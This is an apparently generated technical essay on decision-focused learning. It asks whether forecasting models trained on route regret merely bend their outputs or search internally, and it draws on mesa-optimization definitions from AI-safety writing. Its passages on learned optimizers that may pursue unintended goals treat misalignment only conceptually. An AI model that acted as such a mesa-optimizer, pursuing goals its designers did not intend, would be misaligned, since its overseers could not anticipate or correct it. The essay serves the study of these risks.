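# Optimized for an outcome versus internally optimizing for it in predictors trained on decision quality

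## How a predictor is trained on decision quality, and where optimization can occur

Decision-focused learning is a method for training a forecasting model whose output goes into an optimization program. A delivery company might forecast travel times on a city's roads from the weather and the hour, then pass the forecasts to a routing program that computes the quickest route. Normally the company's engineers would train the forecasting model to be accurate, then connect it to the routing program. In decision-focused learning, they put the routing program inside the training loop and adjust the model according to how good the resulting routes are. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) sets out an influential version of the method and lists inventory planning and investment portfolios as further uses.

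If the training works, the model's forecasts reliably lead to good routes. Training may have only adjusted the forecasts until the routing program returned good routes when given them. Or the model may itself represent the available routes and how good each would be, and compare them while it runs. These two kinds of model can behave identically on the training problem, but they should behave differently when circumstances change.

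### From features to a decision

Information moves through the pipeline in one direction. The predictor takes a list of observed features $x$ (hour, weather, recent traffic) and predicts a cost for each road, giving a vector $\hat c$. The downstream optimizer, or solver, takes $\hat c$ and fixed rules about which decisions are allowed, and returns the decision $w^*(\hat c)$ that would have the lowest total cost if the predictions were true. After the van sets out, the company learns the true costs $c$ and incurs $c^\top w^*(\hat c)$, the true cost of the roads on the chosen route.

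Regret is the part of that bill that a perfect forecast would have avoided:

$$\text{regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

The subtracted term is the cost of the best route under the true values. Engineers can compute it for past trips because they know what every road cost on those trips. A predictor trained for accuracy usually minimizes the squared error $\lVert \hat c - c \rVert^2$ instead, which doesn't involve the solver.

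Suppose two routes to the depot, A and B, have true costs of 10 and 12. A forecast of (13, 12) is off by 3 on A and exact on B, for a squared error of 9. The solver picks B because its forecast cost is lower, and B's true cost is 2 more than A's, so regret is 2. A forecast of (1, 100) is off by 9 on A and 88 on B, for a squared error of 7,825, but the solver picks A, the cheaper route, so regret is 0. The second forecast has about 870 times the squared error of the first but lower regret.

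Two forecasts with the same squared error can lead to different decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), gives the example of choosing between two items whose true values are 2.5 and 3. The forecasts (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have a squared error of 1, but only the first leads to choosing the more valuable item.

A perfect forecast scores zero on both measures, but real predictors make errors, and the measure they are trained on affects which errors they make. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 data points, each pairing one feature with the costs of two roads. The costs depend on the feature nonlinearly, but the predictor can only fit a straight line for each road. Lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the solver takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. Lines fitted to minimize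 regret look nothing like the data, but they cross at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9, where the best choice switches, and they lead to no decision errors on the training set. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe such forecasts as "better" wrong predictions that end up "tricking" the solver into near-optimal solutions.

The advantage depends on the predictor being too simple for the data. Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, points out that training on decisions can be less efficient when the family of candidate predictors contains the true relationship. The solver's answer discards much of the information in each data point, and a predictor trained on regret learns only from what is left.

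### Getting a training signal through the solver

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. When the costs enter the problem linearly, as they do in routing, the slope of regret is zero nearly everywhere and undefined where regret jumps, so it gives gradient descent almost no information about how to change the parameters. If the forecast for A moves from 13 to 12.9, the solver still returns B and regret stays at 2. Regret doesn't change until the forecast reaches 12, where it drops to 0.

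Mandi and colleagues sort the gradient-based remedies into four classes. For smooth problems, such as those with a quadratic objective, one can differentiate the equations that define the best decision to find exactly how fast it changes with the forecast. For linear problems, one can add a small quadratic term during training, so that the solution changes smoothly instead of jumping, and remove the term afterwards. A third approach adds random noise to the forecast, solves the problem many times and averages the answers, which also smooths out the jumps. The fourth replaces regret with a surrogate loss that has a usable slope. The best known is SPO+, from Elmachtoub and Grigas, a convex function that never falls below regret. Some methods use no gradients. For example, *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) perturbs the predictor's parameters, runs the pipeline forward, and favours the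 directions that led to decisions with better objective values.

SPO+ shows on the two routes how the bending comes about. With true costs of 10 and 12, its formula reduces to

$$2\max\bigl(0,\; 1-(\hat c_B-\hat c_A)\bigr).$$

At the forecast (13, 12) the SPO+ loss is 4, and a gradient descent step lowers the forecast for A and raises the forecast for B by the same amount, even though B's forecast was already exactly right. Training on squared error would have left B's forecast unchanged and moved A's from 13 towards 10. If the two forecasts could move freely, gradient descent on SPO+ with small steps would stop at about (12, 13), because the loss is zero once B's forecast exceeds A's by 1.

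The loss is also zero at (1, 100). Training on this trip alone would not push the forecasts that far, but the predictor uses the same parameters for every trip. If adjustments for other trips move this forecast to (1, 100), SPO+ does not pull it back towards the truth.

### Three places where optimization can occur

Two optimization processes are known to occur. Training searches over parameter values for a predictor with low loss, and it normally finishes before anyone uses the predictor. The solver, which programmers wrote and whose workings are understood, searches over routes each time the pipeline runs. The predictor may also perform a search of its own when it computes costs from the features, and this report is about that possibility.

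*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. AI safety researchers now commonly use this form of the distinction. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything itself. When training produces a model that runs its own search, guided by an objective represented inside it, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Researchers disagree about what counts as such a search, but most accounts exclude the bottle cap.

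The pipeline as a whole optimizes, because the solver compares options by their predicted consequences, but this doesn't show whether the predictor itself optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this sort of arrangement, where the learned model supplies only the objective and ordinary code does the searching, as one possible way to weaken the pressure for search to develop inside the model.

They also offer a rough model of when that pressure is strong. Let $P$ be the total selection that training can apply, measured in bits, where one bit halves the space of candidates. Let $N$ be the number of distinct situations that each need their own policy. If the trained model performs $x$ bits of search each time it runs, and building that ability costs training $f(x)$ bits, then each situation benefits from

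$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

When the number of situations $N$ is small, training does best by tuning the model's responses directly. As $N$ grows, each response gets less tuning, and a model that does its own search performs better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, so it is probably weak evidence. Still, it counts against internal search in ordinary decision-focused learning. The rules about which decisions are allowed usually stay fixed throughout training, and the solver already compares the options, so a search inside the predictor would mostly duplicate work.

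Some predictors are simple enough that we can tell by inspection whether they search over decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) tests several decision-focused methods on two standard benchmarks, finding the lowest-cost path across a grid and packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. The predictor on both was linear, so each forecast was a weighted sum of the features, with no step that could compare one path with another. On the shortest-path benchmark, most of the decision-focused methods still reached far lower regret than training on squared error when the true costs were strongly nonlinear. Regret can therefore fall a long way without any search in the predictor, and low regret on the training problem is poor evidence that a predictor searches. A deep network does have room for a search, and whether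 it would develop one under the same training is a separate question.

### Two hypotheses and a new route

On the bent-output hypothesis, training has shaped the predictor's outputs to suit one solver with one set of allowed decisions, and the predictor has no internal representation of routes and their consequences. The predictor is then an implicit policy, because its outputs work as instructions regardless of what they nominally forecast. The pair (1, 100) is in effect the instruction "take A" in the format of a cost estimate. Liu describes models that skip the solver and output a decision directly. A predictor whose outputs are bent far enough does nearly the same job, though it still appears to make forecasts.

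On the internal-search hypothesis, the predictor represents the options and their costs while it runs, compares them, and its outputs depend on the result.

Suppose route A closes and a route D opens, with a true cost of 20 that the predictor forecasts correctly. This is a constraint shift, a change after training to the set of decisions the solver may choose from. Given the (1, 100) forecast, which was perfect by the training measure, the solver compares 100 for B with 20 for D and chooses D. B's true cost is only 12, so the regret is 8. Given the (13, 12) forecast, the solver chooses B and the regret is 0.

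The bent-output hypothesis predicts failures of this kind, mostly in comparisons that training didn't test. While A was open, the forecast for B only had to be higher than the forecast for A, so training never tested how B compared with anything else. Decisions that rest on the comparisons it did test should stay good.

A predictor that searches internally could adapt to the closure of A if it had information about the closure. It could compare the options by their consequences, find that B is now the best route, and output a cost for B below 20. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimizer to be robust in this way, at least with respect to its own objective, because it computes its behaviour from that objective in each new situation. In the standard pipeline, however, the predictor's features describe only weather and traffic, and only the solver receives the list of open routes. A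 predictor that searched over A and B internally would therefore still output (1, 100) after A had closed, and would fail in the same way as a bent one. Failure after a constraint shift is evidence against internal search only if the predictor had access to the new constraints.

Success is also ambiguous, because an accuracy-trained predictor that forecasts (10, 12) will work with any solver and any set of open routes without doing any search. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they trained predictors on the grid task and then swapped the start and the destination. The existing decision-focused methods did much worse after the swap, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the predictors "memorize optimal paths" and had not learned how costs depend on the features. The predictor trained on squared error held up best. Both kinds were linear, so the one that transferred well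 was no more capable of searching than the others.

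## What counts as internally optimizing

A weighted sum of weather readings clearly doesn't search over routes, but it is harder to say whether a deep network optimizes. Two researchers could know everything the network computes and still disagree, because AI safety researchers use several definitions of optimization, and the same system can meet some of them but not others.

### Search guided by a represented objective

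Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The solver and gradient descent both do this, but an image classifier generally doesn't, even though training optimized it for low error.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle, but it has no set of candidates to choose from and no rule for scoring them.

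An observer can still attribute an objective to the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its observed behaviour. Anything has a behavioural objective by this definition. For the bottle cap, it could be "1 for doing what the cap does, 0 for anything else", which fits perfectly but is uninformative. The mesa-objective is the scoring rule that a learned optimizer actually uses in its search, so a system that doesn't search has none.

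Behaviour during training may also fit several objectives equally well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" both describe what a well-trained agent does in these mazes. The two objectives would lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

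The same distinction applies to the delivery company's predictor. Someone who saw only its forecasts and the resulting routes could describe it as aiming for cheap routes, and that description would fit the training records well. The predictor therefore has a behavioural objective, but this doesn't show whether any part of it scores routes against each other.

Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they expect that a system that uses it will pursue a coherent goal, possibly one its designers didn't want. They note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

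### Judging a system by its effects

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan rejects a simple proposal that would let us avoid looking inside a system. On this proposal, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective comes out much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. His first counterexample is a bottle cap, which would count as optimizing for keeping water in the bottle because the water would probably escape without it.

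A defender could require that "optimizer" be the simpler description of the object, which would exclude the cap because "rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. Filan's second example is meant to hold even with this requirement. A liver is hard to describe simply, and its owner's bank balance would be far lower without it, but calling the liver an optimizer of the bank balance still seems wrong.

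The proposal also leaves out things that should count. Filan's later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes a decent Go player who thinks hard about how to win. A Go master stands behind the player without their knowledge, ready to take over if they vanish or start playing badly. Removing the player would raise their side's chance of winning, so by the proposed test the player isn't optimizing for a win. One commenter replied that if the player wanted their side to win by any means, failing to hand over to the master was a shortcoming in their optimization. That seems right for such a goal, but most Go players want to win the game themselves.

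Filan thinks a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, ideally in a way that someone could check by reading the source code without running it. Filan later wrote that they knew of no such definition. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does refer to internal workings, but it relies on the phrase "explicitly represented", which is clear for a program with a labelled cost function and much less clear for a network with millions of weights.

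The problem with the liver example also applies to decision-focused predictors. Replacing one with random numbers raises the delivery company's costs, but so does replacing a predictor trained for accuracy. The effect on costs therefore doesn't show which of them, if either, searches.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that people use "optimization" for two different things, and that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only one of them. A selection process can try a candidate, get feedback on how good it is, and try another, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has only one flight, so it has to turn sensor readings into steering as it goes, and each correction affects what it can do next.

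Demski's examples run from simple controllers to ones that contain selection:

- A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it, without trying out alternatives. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but one can imagine similar devices in which no single part represents the target.
- A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is. Demski suspects, without being sure, that it steers by fixed formulae. If so, it has a model of the world and an objective within that model, and still isn't an optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues.
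- A chess program is a controller, because every move counts in the real game. It is also a selector, because it examines many possible moves before making each one.

The main complaint about the term "mesa-optimizer" is that it is too narrow. A network that works like an elaborate thermostat might push the world hard in a bad direction without searching over anything. Demski thinks such a network could be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan to deceive. There is still a practical reason to keep the narrow term, because a network that searches contains a scoring rule for researchers to find, and an elaborate thermostat may not.

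Demski compares the difference to that between a map and the territory. A search inside a controller picks the best option according to the controller's model, but the controller's success depends on what really happens. For the two routes with true costs of 10 and 12, the solver receives the forecast (1, 100) and picks the route with a predicted cost of 1. That is the best route according to the forecast, but the van's actual cost is 10. When route A closed and the solver chose D over B, it again picked the best route according to its forecast, but the company's cost was 8 higher than necessary.

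One commenter on Demski's post proposed treating internal search as a special case of externally visible optimization. Another objected that a search over a false model may fail to optimize anything in the environment. The closed-route example supports this objection.

### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Flint's *The ground of optimization* treats optimization as a property of a whole system, rather than looking for the part that does the optimizing. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system in a weak sense, because it still ends up at the bottom if pushed. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball there makes the system much more robust, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier.

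Flint's computational example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, starting from a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change and the program still converges on 1.41421356. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after similar interference.

The bottle cap is not an optimizing system in Flint's classification because water that has left the bottle doesn't tend to go back in. A feed-forward network that identifies faces by passing information through its layers once is also not an optimizing system in his classification. The liver is part of a larger optimizing system, a person earning money, and Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes.

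The advantage of this definition is that we can test whether a system meets it by interfering with the system, without first deciding what counts as a represented objective. Its weakness is that it counts the ball as optimizing. *Defining optimization* calls this the problem of attractors as boring optimization, because very simple physical systems settle into stable states and most people want "optimization" to mean something more impressive. Flint accepts that the ball counts and treats optimization as a matter of degree.

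Flint also asks how easily a system could be retargeted, meaning whether a tiny change would leave it just as robust but aimed at something else. Altering a few memory cells might send the robot's ball to a new location, but no tiny change to a ball and a valley would do the same. If a programmer flips one sign in the pipeline's solver, on a road network with a finite list of allowed routes, the solver will look for the most expensive route instead of the cheapest. A linear decision-focused predictor has no separate setting for its target, so engineers would normally have to retrain its weights to shift its forecasts towards a different outcome.

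### Products of selection that don't pursue what selected them

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses evolution to argue that something optimized for an outcome need not pursue that outcome. Human taste buds favour sugar and fat because those were the scarcest important foods fifty thousand years ago. Both are now plentiful in rich countries and often harmful, but people's taste buds haven't changed. Evolution selected taste buds for their effect on reproduction, but they respond to sugar whether or not that effect still holds.

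The main reply is that a system can both execute an adaptation and pursue a goal. A chess computer only executes instructions, but by executing them it searches for good moves. Evolution produced plants, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as running heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and humans, who also plan. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's point still holds, which is that selection for an outcome doesn't show that the product pursues that outcome, or that it pursues anything. *Optimisation*, an essay on selective and predictive processes, similarly distinguishes behaviour selected for achieving an outcome from behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve it, and says that many real cases mix the two.

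Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applies this kind of argument to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards for good behaviour. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Turner sees no reason this would make the robot seek the button press itself. Turner says a similar lesson applies to loss signals, and decision-focused learning trains predictors with one.

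Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but mostly didn't produce organisms that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always came with reward in training. If the goal was the only red object in training, the process selected just as strongly for agents that reach red objects.

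Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. The definition doesn't require internal search or an explicit representation of reward. According to a note added in 2023, the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's action probabilities directly and don't learn a model of the environment.

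The most detailed reply, an answer in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that the conclusion can fail even for those methods. In its example, only the left of two levers gives a reward at first. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if the rewards are swapped after training. The same method can also train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and here receives the history of its rewards over many such swaps as input. After a new swap, this network might pull the wrong lever five times without reward and then switch to the other, although its weights are frozen. On this account, training has produced an inner algorithm that tracks where the reward is and pursues it.

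This is a good argument against inferring how a trained system works from the name of its training method. It is weaker evidence that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is also the task, so the agent never has to choose between task and reward. According to the same answer, a one-line rule could replace the recurrent network: if the recent rewards add up to more than five, repeat the last action; otherwise, switch. This rule also adapts to swaps, without predicting either lever's reward or comparing the two. So a system can receive information about a change and adapt to it without searching.

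### Four systems under each definition

Four systems the delivery company could build illustrate how much the choice of definition matters. The first, the accuracy-trained predictor, is a linear regression fitted to past costs. The second, the linear decision-focused predictor, has the same form, but engineers trained it on the quality of the routes. The third combines the decision-focused predictor with its solver. The fourth is a hypothetical deep network that receives the traffic data and the list of open roads, works out the costs of several routes in its hidden layers, compares them, and outputs the cheapest. The network learned this search in training instead of being programmed to do it.

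| Test | Accuracy-trained predictor | Linear decision-focused predictor | Predictor with solver | Network that searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search with a represented objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, in the solver | Yes |
| Better results than if absent or random (the proposal Filan rejects) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selection (Demski) | No | No | Yes, in the solver | Yes |
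| Control (Demski) | Weak at best | Weak at best | Yes, if it replans during the trip | Yes, if it replans during the trip |
| Returns to a target after disturbance (Flint) | No | No | Depends on what one disturbs | Depends on how it searches |
| Pursues a goal beyond executing adaptations (Yudkowsky) | No | No | Yes, low predicted cost | Yes, whatever its scoring rule favours |
| Prefers the training signal to the task (Turner) | No | No | No | Only if its scoring rule is the training signal |

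These verdicts apply the definitions to cases that most of the essays don't discuss, and some are debatable. Control is the hardest to judge for the two linear predictors. They turn sensor readings into an output that affects the world, but they get no feedback within a trip, so they look more like a fixed response than a thermostat.

The first two columns match in every row. Changing the training loss from squared error to regret changed what the linear predictor was optimized for, but did not make it an optimizer under any of these definitions. The test of effects can show a difference of degree, since the decision-focused predictor may lead to lower-cost routes, but that is a difference in how well the predictor does its job.

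Adding the solver changes several verdicts on whether the system optimizes, even though the predictor's weights stay the same. The answer therefore depends on whether "the system" means the predictor alone or the predictor and solver together. Even together, they aren't a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote the search.

Flint's test must also specify where the disturbance occurs. Many solvers improve a candidate route step by step. If someone alters the candidate midway, a solver that is guaranteed to find the optimum will typically still end at the route with the lowest predicted cost. If someone alters the forecast instead, the solver will find the best route for the wrong costs, and nothing will correct the forecast. A diverted van recovers only if the company reruns the pipeline from the van's new position.

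Hubinger and colleagues' definition and Flint's differ most on the network that searches. The first clearly counts it as an optimizer. But suppose the network compares routes in one pass through its layers, and someone overwrites the score it has computed for one route. Later layers don't have to recompute that score, so the network may output a bad route. By Flint's test, it then looks much like the face recognizer. Flint's definition also counts a thermostat and a room as an optimizing system, though they do no search. Whether a predictor searches internally is a matter for Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A robustness test can give evidence of internal search but doesn't measure it directly.

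### Why a linear predictor has no room for search

A linear predictor computes each road's cost as

$$\hat c_j = b_j + \sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ are the features, and the weights $W_{ji}$ and constants $b_j$ are fixed after training. To choose between two routes, a program has to do something equivalent to finding the smaller of two costs, and no formula of this form can do that. The smaller of 0 and 2 is 0, and so is the smaller of 2 and 0. Halfway between these two inputs lies the pair (1, 1), for which a linear formula would have to give the halfway point between its two earlier answers, which is 0. The correct answer is 1.

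The same is true of Elmachtoub and Grigas's example with two roads, where the trained lines cross close to the point where the best road changes. The predictor multiplies and adds in the same way on both sides of the crossing. The solver compares the two forecasts and switches roads at the crossing. Earlier, the training program compared the results of different decisions and adjusted the weights until the lines crossed in a useful place. The weights reflect the result of those comparisons, much as the cap's shape reflects the result of the designer's.

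Some optimization problems have solutions that are linear in their inputs. If the task is to choose a quantity $w$ that minimizes $\tfrac12 q w^2 - cw$, with $q$ positive and fixed, the answer is $w = c/q$. A linear map can output exactly what a search would have found, so we can't rule out search here by showing that the function is too simple. We have to look at the computation, and a single division contains no candidates and no scores. The same is true of a program that prints a stored value for the square root of two, even though it prints the same number as Flint's gradient descent program, which does search. Choosing among separate routes isn't one of these smooth problems, so a linear predictor for routing is too simple to match a search's output, and its computation also contains no candidates or scores. This assumes that the features are raw measurements. If one of them were the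 output of another route planner, there would be a search upstream of the predictor.

Suppose a deep network is trained on regret and forecasts costs of 1 and 100 for routes A and B, which actually cost 10 and 12. These distorted forecasts are not by themselves evidence that the network searched, found that A is better and is steering the solver towards it. A linear predictor can produce the same pair from its weights alone, and decision-focused training can push the two forecasts apart without any search inside the predictor. Such distortion could become evidence of search if networks that search distorted their forecasts in a recognizably different way, but a researcher would have to show that separately.

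The argument doesn't rule out search in deep networks. For positive costs $a$ and $b$,

$$\min(a,b) = \max(0,a) - \max(0,a-b),$$

and each term on the right is what a rectified linear unit, a standard component of neural networks, can compute. Two such units are enough to find the smaller of two numbers. They would be part of a search over routes only if $a$ and $b$ represented what those routes would cost, and the same two units could just as well be cutting off a forecast at some maximum value.

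## What the decision loss fixes and what it leaves open

A deep network has the capacity to compare routes, but whether training favours this depends on what affects the loss. A forecast affects regret only through the decision the solver returns.

### Writing a decision as a forecast

Many decisions are lists of yes/no answers, one for each road or item. Let $v$ be such a decision, with $v_j = 1$ if the route uses road $j$ and $v_j = 0$ if it doesn't. Take any $v$ that the rules allow, and suppose the predictor outputs

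$$\hat c = \mathbf 1 - 2v,$$

which is $-1$ for every road on the route and $+1$ for every other road. A solver that minimizes a linear cost will then return $v$. The predicted cost of any allowed decision $w$ is

$$(\mathbf 1 - 2v)^\top w = d(w,v) - |v|,$$

where $d(w,v)$ is the number of roads on which the two decisions differ and $|v|$ is the number of roads in $v$. Only $v$ itself has a difference of zero, so it is the unique cheapest choice. On a network of five roads, the route that uses roads 1 and 4 becomes the forecast $(-1, 1, 1, -1, 1)$. Its predicted cost is $-2$, and every other allowed route has a predicted cost of at least $-1$. For a knapsack, where the solver maximizes value, the signs are reversed.

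The trick also works without negative travel times, which would look odd to an engineer. The forecast can be 1 for each road on the chosen route and 100 for every other road, provided that the route has fewer than 100 roads and no loops. The (1, 100) forecast for routes A and B has this form. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that multiplying a forecast by any positive number leaves its regret unchanged.

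A predictor can therefore work as an implicit policy. It maps the features to a decision and encodes that decision as costs, which the solver decodes. If the predictor is flexible enough, the pipeline can implement any rule for choosing among allowed yes/no decisions, even though the predictor nominally outputs costs.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that ordinary two-class classification is a special case of this setup. The decision is a single number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and its true cost is either $-1$ or $+1$. Regret is 0 if the forecast has the right sign and 1 if it doesn't, so when the true cost is 1, forecasts of 0.01 and 1,000 both have zero regret. Liu similarly describes training on regret with any finite list of candidate decisions as sorting inputs into classes, one per decision, where some mistakes cause more regret than others.

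### Why regret can't tell the code from an accurate forecast

For each candidate decision, there is a set of cost vectors that make it the best choice. Liu shows that these sets are cones, which divide up the space of possible forecasts. If two forecasts $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ lie inside the same cone, then

$$\text{regret}(\hat c_1, c) - \text{regret}(\hat c_2, c) = c^\top\bigl(w^*(\hat c_1) - w^*(\hat c_2)\bigr) = 0$$

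for every possible $c$. Suppose one predictor forecasts every cost exactly, and another works out the best decision and outputs $\mathbf 1 - 2v$. Both have zero regret on every trip. Collecting more trips wouldn't separate them, because the difference is zero whatever costs the new trips turn out to have.

Liu shows that regret is at most the size of the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the chosen decision and the best one, so small errors lead to good decisions. Low regret does not limit the prediction error, however, because a forecast can be arbitrarily far from the truth and still lie in the right cone.

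SPO+ does respond to more than the decision, because the best option has to win by a margin, but a scaled code can meet this requirement too. If $v$ is the best decision under the true costs and the predictor outputs $k(\mathbf 1 - 2v)$, the SPO+ formula reduces to

$$\max_w \bigl[\,c^\top(w - v) - 2k\,d(w,v)\,\bigr].$$

Adding or removing one road changes the true cost by at most the largest absolute value of any entry in $c$, so the loss is zero once $k$ is at least half that value. If no road costs more than 20, forecasts of $-10$ and $+10$ give zero loss. The exact forecast also has zero SPO+ loss, so when the features fully determine a trip's costs, SPO+ can't distinguish the two predictors either.

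### The conditional mean is also optimal

None of this means that training on regret must distort the forecasts. Features rarely determine costs exactly, so the best the company can do is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost given the features. When costs enter linearly,

$$\mathbb E[c^\top w \mid x] = \mathbb E[c \mid x]^\top w,$$

so the expected cost of any decision depends only on the conditional mean $\mathbb E[c \mid x]$, the average cost vector among trips with those features. A predictor that outputs this mean leads the solver to a decision with the lowest expected cost. The mean is also what minimizes expected squared error.

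Suppose road A costs 8 on half of the days and 16 on the rest, road B always costs 13, and the features don't reveal which kind of day it is. The mean forecast is (12, 13), so the solver picks A. On the days when A costs 16, this choice has a regret of 3, so the average regret is 1.5. The coded forecast $(-1, 1)$ also picks A and has the same average regret. Always picking B would have a regret of 5 on the days when A costs 8 and none on the rest, for an average of 2.5. The extra regret of 1 equals the difference between the two roads' mean costs. Liu proves that, in general, a forecast's expected regret exceeds the mean forecast's by the regret it would have if the mean were the true cost vector.

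Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the mean minimizes expected regret whenever it has a unique best decision. So does any other forecast whose unique best decision is also best under the mean. The mean can fail to minimize expected regret when several decisions tie for best under it, because Elmachtoub and Grigas define regret as if the solver picks the worst of the tied decisions. In their example, the true cost has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decision is again a number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A forecast of 0 makes all decisions tie and has an expected regret of about 0.80, compared with about 0.40 for a forecast of 1, whose only best decision is $-\tfrac12$. This exception disappears if ties are broken by a fixed rule, as Liu assumes.

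Liu shows that as a forecast moves away from the true cost vector along a straight line, its regret can stay flat or rise but can't fall. A distorted forecast often has the same regret as the accurate one, but no forecast has lower regret than the accurate one.

Under some conditions, SPO+ favours the accurate forecast over the code. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the costs have a probability density that is positive everywhere and symmetric about the mean, and that the mean has a unique best decision. They prove that the mean then minimizes the expected SPO+ loss. They also state that it is the only minimizer, but this is true only if decisions can vary in every direction. If the van must take exactly one of two roads, SPO+ depends only on the difference between the two forecasts, so it can determine that difference but not the overall level of the forecasts.

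The conditions on the distribution also matter. In the example with roads A and B, costs take only two possible values, and the expected SPO+ loss is the same for any forecast in which B minus A is between $-1.5$ and 2.5. That range includes the correct difference of 1, but also negative differences, which make the solver choose the wrong road.

The result that the mean is optimal assumes that costs are linear and do not depend on the decision, and that the constraints are known. Liu gives an example where the mean fails, in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand. If each unit costs 2 to order and each lost sale costs 10, the best order is the 80th percentile of demand. A predictor trained on the shop's costs should forecast that percentile, which would be too high as an estimate of average demand. For some problems with several products, no single forecast of demand leads to the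 best decision.

### What moves the forecasts away from the truth

If an accurate predictor is available and optimal, the decision loss alone does not explain why trained forecasts end up distorted. One cause of distortion is a class of predictors too simple to include an accurate one, as in the example of the two crossing lines. Training with least squares then keeps errors small where data are common, while training on regret moves them to where they do little harm to decisions.

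Gupta and Huang isolate this effect in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024), using one yes/no decision and one feature $x$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The expected cost of saying yes is 2 at $x = 0$ and falls in a straight line to $-0.2$ at $x = 0.55$, where its slope can change. The predictor can only fit a straight line. If the slope doesn't change, the predictor can match the expected cost exactly, and every method they tested had regret below 0.6% of the optimal value even with 20 training examples.

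If the cost instead stays at $-0.2$ after 0.55, no straight line can fit it. The right decision is still simple, since yes is better whenever $x$ is above 0.5. Any downward-sloping line that crosses zero at 0.5 makes no mistakes. A line fitted by least squares to unlimited data would cross zero at about 1.14. Its decisions would be wrong over about a third of the feature's range and would lose about 42% of the saving that the best rule achieves.

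Decision-focused training doesn't automatically find the better line. In this experiment, SPO+ was nearly as vulnerable to the wrong model class as least squares. The noise was skewed, which breaks the symmetry condition, but SPO+ still did poorly when Gupta and Huang made it symmetric. Of the methods they compared, only their own losses had excess regret that shrank towards zero as the amount of data grew.

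Those losses use the lowest predicted cost $V(\hat c) = \min_w \hat c^\top w$. If the forecast shifts slightly in the direction of the true costs $c$, $V$ changes at the rate $c^\top w^*(\hat c)$, which is the true cost of the chosen decision. One version of the loss therefore replaces that cost with

$$\frac{V(\hat c) - V(\hat c - hc)}{h}$$

for a small $h$, which has a usable slope. Gupta and Huang prove that minimizing this loss approaches the lowest regret available in the class, even when the class doesn't contain the truth, provided that the forecasts have a smooth enough distribution. The loss isn't convex, though, so gradient descent may not find its minimum.

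When the class of predictors is right, the theory favours training for accuracy first. Gupta and Huang report that *Fast rates for contextual linear optimization*, by Hu, Kallus and Mao, proves that a least-squares predictor's regret then falls to zero faster, as data accumulate, than that of a predictor chosen to minimize regret on the training set. They report that Elmachtoub, Lam, Zhang and Zhao (2023) similarly found that accuracy-first training does better when the class is right and that end-to-end training helps most when the class is wrong.

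The shortest-path results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with this. The true costs are polynomial, so their linear predictor approximates them less well as the degree rises. At degree 2, regret was 0.135% of the optimal cost for least squares, 0.120% for SPO+ and 0.104% for PEAR, their own method. The differences among these three are smaller than the variation between training runs, and one older decision-focused method did much worse, at 0.509%. At degree 8, regret was 15.4% for least squares, 4.4% for SPO+ and 4.2% for PEAR.

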